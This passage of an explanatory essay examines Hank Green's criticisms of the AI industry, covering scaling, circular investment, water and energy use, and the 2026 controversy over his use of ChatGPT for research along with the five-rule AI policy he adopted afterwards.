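Gains from larger models can be disappointing and very expensive without showing that models have stopped improving with scale. The summary's evidence that they have is Orion, an OpenAI model five to ten times the size of GPT-4 that did not improve in proportion, along with similar results at Meta and xAI. But earlier research gave no reason to expect proportional improvement. Developers measure a model's error in predicting text as its "loss", which typically falls as a small power of the computing used in training. If the exponent is 0.05, ten times the computing multiplies the reducible part of the loss by 10^−0.05,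 or about 0.89, an 11% reduction.

Newport could still be right that small models will make better businesses, since loss measures how well a model predicts, not how profitable it is. His technical claim also matters less to the debate about superintelligence than it may seem, because researchers could find another method. A safety researcher who commented on Newport's *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?* also doubted that language models would lead to superintelligence, but "strenuously" disagreed that this was a reason to drop the subject.

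### The circular investment

In *The State of the AI Industry is Freaking Me Out* (2025), Green worried that AI companies and their suppliers might be creating much of one another's demand. He traced a loop of chip purchases, investments and service contracts, according to Summyt's machine-generated summary.

Suppose Nvidia, which makes most of the high-end chips for AI, invests $10 billion in OpenAI. OpenAI spends that money on computing from a cloud company, which spends it on Nvidia's chips. Nvidia has sold $10 billion of chips and owns part of OpenAI, and the cloud company has gained a large customer. The chips and the sales are real, but the money came from Nvidia, and nobody outside these three companies has paid for anything yet.

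This isn't necessarily improper. Manufacturers have long helped customers pay for their goods, and the arrangement works if outside customers eventually buy enough of the final product. It becomes dangerous when investors take the chip sales as proof of that outside demand and invest even more. If OpenAI then failed to earn enough, it would cut its spending on computing, the cloud company would order fewer chips, and Nvidia would lose sales just as its stake in OpenAI lost value.

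In his video, Green put OpenAI's value at about $500 billion and its revenue at about $12 billion, a ratio of roughly 42 to 1. Whether that valuation is absurd depends on growth. If OpenAI eventually kept a quarter of its revenue as profit and investors paid 25 times annual profit for the company, it would need $80 billion in annual revenue to justify the price, nearly seven times what it had. It would reach that level in less than three years if revenue doubled every year, but if growth stalled, the price would make no sense.

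This is why Green was scornful when he thought OpenAI was preparing to sell advertising. "If the business model of OpenAI is advertising, then it's nothing," he said in his Sora 2 video. He understood the original plan as replacing the work of 40% of people at a fraction of the cost. "Nothing" is an exaggeration, given how much Google and Meta earn from advertising, but he was right that the two plans imply very different amounts of money.

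A technology can be useful and still attract too much investment. Nineteenth-century railways carried passengers but ruined many of their investors. AI companies could likewise build for more demand than there will be, or the demand could come too late for them to pay their debts.

### How much water AI uses

Green's video *Why is Everyone So Wrong About AI Water Use??* (December 2025) is mostly about why estimates of AI's water use differ so widely, but he also worried about unused chips. A viewer's *Notes on Hank Green's Video on AI Water Usage* (2025) lists as the "bigger question" what happens if companies buy all these processors and use them less than they projected.

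Chips turn electricity into heat, and many data centres remove it by evaporating water, which is then lost to the local supply. Power stations also use water to generate the electricity, and factories use it to make the chips. An estimate of AI's water use may include all of this or only the cooling. It may also count all the water a power station takes from a river, or subtract what the station puts back. AI companies publish too little for outsiders to work out how much water they use, a point that a viewer on the Privacy Guides forum took from Green's video.

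The Prindle Institute (2026), an ethics centre, cites a claim by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that a ChatGPT query uses about one fifteenth of a teaspoon of water. A fact sheet from Indiana University gives 16.9 ounces, a small bottle of water, for a single conversation. That is about 1,500 times Altman's figure, or about 30 times if a conversation contains fifty queries. Per-query figures usually leave out the water used to train the model and make the chips, which may explain some of the difference.

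Green's best-known comparison was between AI's water use and farming's. He put AI's worldwide use at about 260 billion gallons a year and American corn's at 20 trillion, about 77 times as much. Roughly 40% of the corn becomes fuel, so by these figures corn grown for fuel uses about 31 times as much water as AI.

Indiana University's fact sheet has a projection that AI will use 4.2 to 6.6 billion cubic metres of water a year by 2027. That is 1.1 to 1.7 trillion gallons, or four to seven times Green's figure, but American corn would still use about 11 to 18 times as much. AI is probably not a leading cause of water shortage across the US or the world.

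But water supply is local. If a town's treatment plant can supply 10 million gallons a day and residents and businesses already use 9 million, a data centre that needs 2 million would leave the town short, however much water farmers use in another state. The same data centre might cause no trouble beside a large river. Green also pointed out that many data centres use municipal water treated to drinking standards, while much of farming uses untreated water. A gallon used for cooling can therefore put more strain on a town's pipes and treatment plant than a gallon used to grow corn.

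Andy Masley, who writes about AI's environmental effects, defends the industry more strongly than Green does. *Data Centers Are Fine, Actually* (Bateman and Masley, 2026) argues that data centres do not use especially large amounts of resources and that people are wrong to blame them for draining reservoirs, straining electricity grids and raising bills. Others who share his view note that AI in the US uses about as much water as the country's golf courses.

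Comparisons like these are a good answer to someone who thinks each question to ChatGPT seriously harms the environment, but they are of little use to a town deciding on a planning application for a data centre, because the water used by golf courses and cornfields elsewhere doesn't affect the town's supply. Masley could fairly reply that the town should judge a data centre by the same standard as any other factory, and that some data centres would pass easily. This is consistent with Green's view that some places can spare the water and others can't.

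Green's concern about electricity was closer to his concern about investment. According to the unsigned summary of his video with Newport, he thought AI companies played down their energy needs while power companies exaggerated them to get the public to fund new infrastructure. If utilities build for data centres that never use the power, households could pay for the unneeded infrastructure through their bills.

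## Green's own use of ChatGPT and the dispute of August 2026

By the summer of 2026, Green had been publicly criticising AI companies and their products for most of a year. He was also relying on ChatGPT to research his videos, which he acknowledged only after viewers noticed an odd phrase in one of them.

### "I appreciate the pushback"

On 22 July Green posted *You Have Never Seen a Normal Star* on hankschannel. The video included a graphic showing how a sphere's volume grows with its radius. Plagiarism Today's *The Hank Green AI Controversy* describes the graphic as clearly AI-generated and mathematically wrong. Green apologised, said he had found the image online while in a rush, and cut that part of the video.

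A week later Complexly posted an episode of "Ask Hank Anything" about human language, with fellow creator SoupyTime as the guest. In a cutaway to "future Hank", Green answered a pointed question by saying, "A better way to say it, and I appreciate the pushback, is" that a word is a human invention, which bodies and brains make together. Pearl (2026) pointed out in *YouTuber Hank Green Is Facing a Fan Revolt Over His AI Use* that chatbots often produce the phrase about pushback after a user corrects a mistake. Many viewers concluded that Green had pasted a chatbot's reply into his script and read it out. This was plausible, since a Canadian lawmaker had made the same mistake only days before, according to Plagiarism Today.

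Green denied it in a post on X, which he later deleted. He said he had ad-libbed the line to SoupyTime. But he conceded that the video had an "AI feel" and that he had been under great pressure to finish it. "I was relying too much on generated notes," he wrote, in a passage preserved in *Hank Green’s problem is not with AI* (Lindsay, 2026). He then apologised at greater length on the Reddit forum of the Nerdfighters, the brothers' fan community.

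The disputed sentence is consistent with both accounts. A presenter answering a guest's objection might well thank the guest for it, and a chatbot's revised draft might contain the same words. Only the script or Green's ChatGPT history could show which account is correct.

Green's denial is plausible, but he weakened it on Reddit. He wrote that he did not think his words had ever stopped being his own, then added that he had been moving so fast that "my own process isn't actually clear to me". Someone who works quickly from generated notes could repeat a phrase from them aloud without noticing, so Green could have improvised the line, as he said, even if it originally came from a chatbot.

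Alex Shultz of the newsletter Hard Reset thought it "probably worse" if Green was telling the truth, since he would then be "emulating the cadence of a chatbot". That seems harsh, because picking up a stock phrase is a smaller fault than reading out a machine's text and lying about it. The effect may also be common. Daphne Ippolito, who researches natural language processing at Carnegie Mellon University, told Randolph that people in academia who rely on AI for writing start to communicate like it. What they say is still authentically theirs, but they say it differently. She calls this the "homogenization of language".

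Green admitted to using ChatGPT heavily for research, including notes that it generated, but has denied that it wrote his scripts. Some later accounts confuse the two. An article from the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) states as fact that he left AI phrasing in a script and says he admitted to relying on AI for script writing, although his admissions on X and Reddit were about research.

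### How Green said it had harmed his work

Green still thought ChatGPT was very useful for finding papers, and said it quickly gave him many he hadn't known existed. But he complained that it had not left him free "to find all of my own ways into and around a topic", and *‘I’m mortified’* (Rogelberg, 2026) quotes this complaint at length.

Suppose a presenter is preparing a video on why the stars people can see are unusual. Without a chatbot, he might read three papers of little use, follow a footnote in a fourth to an old survey, and then call an astronomer who tells him something that isn't in any of them. Most of that effort is wasted, but the idea for a video often comes from it. A chatbot can give him ten relevant papers and a summary within minutes, already organized around the usual explanation. Every fact may be right, and he would have little reason to look further.

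Green also described the habit as unhealthy. He wrote about the "dopamine" he got from interacting with LLMs and from "doing more and more and more and more", and said this had disconnected him from how other people felt about AI. His wife, Katherine, and his brother John had both told him he was not being healthy.

Lindsay argues that the story is about burnout and that Green "does not have a problem with AI". She objects to headlines about AI "addiction", a word he never used, and points out that he kept returning to how much he had taken on. There is plenty to support her, including a fan-run counter of the days since Green last started something new, which stood at 13 when YouTube profiled him. But her conclusion goes too far, because Green's complaint about losing his own ways of approaching a topic would apply even to a presenter with plenty of time. ChatGPT also probably made the overcommitment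 worse, because it is tempting to promise more videos when each one takes less research.

Green did not renounce AI and called himself "not a pure AI-hater", but he objected to how developers train the models, the economic power of AI companies and the climate risks. These objections apply to ChatGPT as much as to any other model, and using it less does not answer them. Green did not try to reconcile them with his own use of it. He told readers that they probably disagreed with him about how or even whether people should use AI, and that his audience was "more likely to be right than I am".

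Green also said he would cut back on his projects. Rogelberg reported that Green planned to pause hankschannel and two daily word puzzles, SMUSH and 4×3. Pearl reported that only the puzzles would stop and that the channel would publish less often.

### The AI policy

On Friday 7 August Green published a Vlogbrothers video setting out five rules for his future work. He had held a version of the first for some time, and before the dispute had told Digiday that finding ChatGPT's words in a script would mean "a failure of the policy". The wording quoted below is from UTS.

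| Rule | What it does |
|---|---|
| 1. No part of a script may be "written, edited, or outlined by an LLM." | Extends the older rule from wording to editing and structure |
| 2. "The thesis of a video will always originate with a human." | Keeps the main idea human, though an LLM could still help to test it |
| 3. "No image or music in a video will be generated by AI." | Covers cases like the star graphic; Green promises "best efforts" to remove anything included by accident |
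| 4. "LLM outputs will never be trusted as a source." | Allows an LLM to find a paper, but not to stand in for it |
| 5. "Informational / educational videos will contain links to primary sources in the description." | Lets viewers check the claims |

The rules cover what viewers suspected more thoroughly than what Green admitted. They forbid AI scripts, which he denies having used, but they still allow him to ask ChatGPT for papers, and it is unclear whether generated notes count as an outline. Green could come up with a thesis himself and still base it on papers that a chatbot picked. He can guard against this by working more slowly, but the rules don't require it.

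Viewers can check the links themselves and may spot an AI image, but they have to trust Green on the rest. He also did not promise to tell them which videos he had used an LLM to research.

Even so, he didn't have to adopt a policy this strict. YouTube requires creators to disclose realistic AI content, and in May 2026 it began adding labels automatically when its systems detect significant photorealistic AI use. That rule doesn't cover a presenter who talks on camera about research he did with ChatGPT. Chris Hall, the researcher who wrote the UTS article, interviewed fact-based YouTubers for his doctorate and found that they follow norms much like those of journalists, such as correcting errors, showing their sources and disclosing sponsors. Other YouTubers and the audience enforce these norms, rather than a regulator. For example, the video journalist Johnny Harris began linking to his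 sources after several channels fact-checked him.

### What a creator owes an audience

The strictest viewers felt Green broke their trust simply by using AI without telling them. One Reddit commenter called the affair "disgusting" and predicted it would set science communication back years. Donaldson (2026), in *If Even Hank Green Uses AI, What Hope Is There*, called the technology a "plagiarism machine" and wrote that people expect its users to be "smarmy tech bros".

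The best argument for this view is that undisclosed use of AI in one video gives viewers reason to doubt the others, since they can't see how any of them were made. This happened to Green almost at once. In 2025 he and SciShow had apologised for the way an episode presented knitting, and most people had accepted that as human error. After the August admission, some asked whether AI had written that episode too. Green denied it and pointed to Complexly's AI policy, but he was now defending work unrelated to the original complaint. Complexly was also vulnerable because it had told viewers of its AI course that all its videos were human-made.

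The strict view is hard to apply because AI is already part of so much ordinary software. Axios' *AI is entertainment's scarlet letter* (2026) describes how the trade paper Deadline drew criticism for a headline implying that the director Gregg Araki had used AI in a film. The tool was a kind of audio processing much older than LLMs. A viewer who objects to any AI would have to object to that too, and probably to web search.

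Others see AI research help as no different in kind from a search engine or a human assistant. Kanta Dihal, who teaches science communication at Imperial College London, told Randolph that scientists publish too much for anyone to follow at a human pace, so she welcomes a system that does "the filtering and the data trawling". Joe Hanson, host of the PBS series *Be Smart*, has used AI to get through complicated topics. The Heatmap journalist Matthew Zeitlin observed that Green was getting the productivity gains that AI companies advertise.

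A chatbot is comparable to a search engine if it only finds papers and the presenter reads them, but not if it also summarises them, because it then also selects what matters. A human assistant does that too, and few viewers would feel cheated to learn that a presenter had one. But different assistants notice different things, while thousands of creators asking the same model similar questions are likely to get similar answers. Raven Baxter, a molecular biologist who makes science videos as "Raven the Science Maven", uses AI for coding and for learning what interests her audience, but prefers to ask other scientists about subjects outside her expertise. She would like science communicators to "rebel" against AI and go back to relying on one another. A colleague can tell her that she is asking the wrong question, or that scientists in the field have changed their minds since the paper came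 out. Asking colleagues takes time, which Green says he didn't have.

Hanson doubts there is a universal rule. He thinks creators should be honest about what they do and let their audience's reaction decide what is acceptable. He said trust "is our currency". On this view, the same practice could be fine on one channel and a betrayal on another, and Green misjudged his viewers. One fan wrote that, whatever the merits of AI, the community the brothers had built over 20 years was never going to accept it.

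Jim Louderback, a former chief executive of VidCon, congratulated Green on his transparency. In *AI Is a Harsh Mistress*, he cited studies by Kit, Wondercraft and others that found 75–80% of creators use AI somewhere in their process. Wondercraft sells AI audio tools, and "somewhere" could mean a spelling check, so the figure is weak evidence of how many work as Green did. Louderback's own newsletter is a better example of openness, because it ends with a note that he wrote all of it and used AI for light editing, cover art and challenging his assumptions.

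Axios argued that disclosing AI use and denying it can both fail, because audiences treat someone who uses a chatbot to guide their thinking like someone who generates the whole work. This is presumably why more creators don't disclose their use. Axios's other example was the author Jerry Falade, who lost a $2 million book deal amid rumours of AI use that he denied. His case supports the argument less than it seems to, since Deadline reported that the worry was financial. AI use might have made the book impossible to copyright.

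Some experimental evidence suggests that labels can backfire. ScienceBlog's *AI Disclosure Labels Reduce Trust in True Science Posts* describes a study in the *Journal of Science Communication* in which labels identifying posts as AI-generated lowered trust in true posts and raised it in false ones. If so, disclosure can hurt accurate communicators and help inaccurate ones. But the study dealt with generated text rather than using AI for research, and a label on a post is not much like an explanation from a presenter people have watched for years.

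Public relations professionals also risk misjudging how much their audience dislikes AI. Axios' *The AI perception bubble* (2026) cites a Gartner survey in which half of American consumers preferred brands that keep generative AI out of their advertising and other public content. A separate Muck Rack survey found that 80% of public relations professionals use generative AI in their work. People whose colleagues use a tool every day can easily forget how it looks to outsiders, and Green said much the same about himself.

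Green would probably have lost some viewers if he had announced in the spring that he used ChatGPT to find papers. But he would have chosen the timing and wording, and nobody could have accused him of hiding it. Others in the business seem to have drawn a similar lesson. By late August, *Inside the Creator AI Reckoning* (Cobb, 2026) reported that many creators and the companies that work with them were reconsidering their use of AI.
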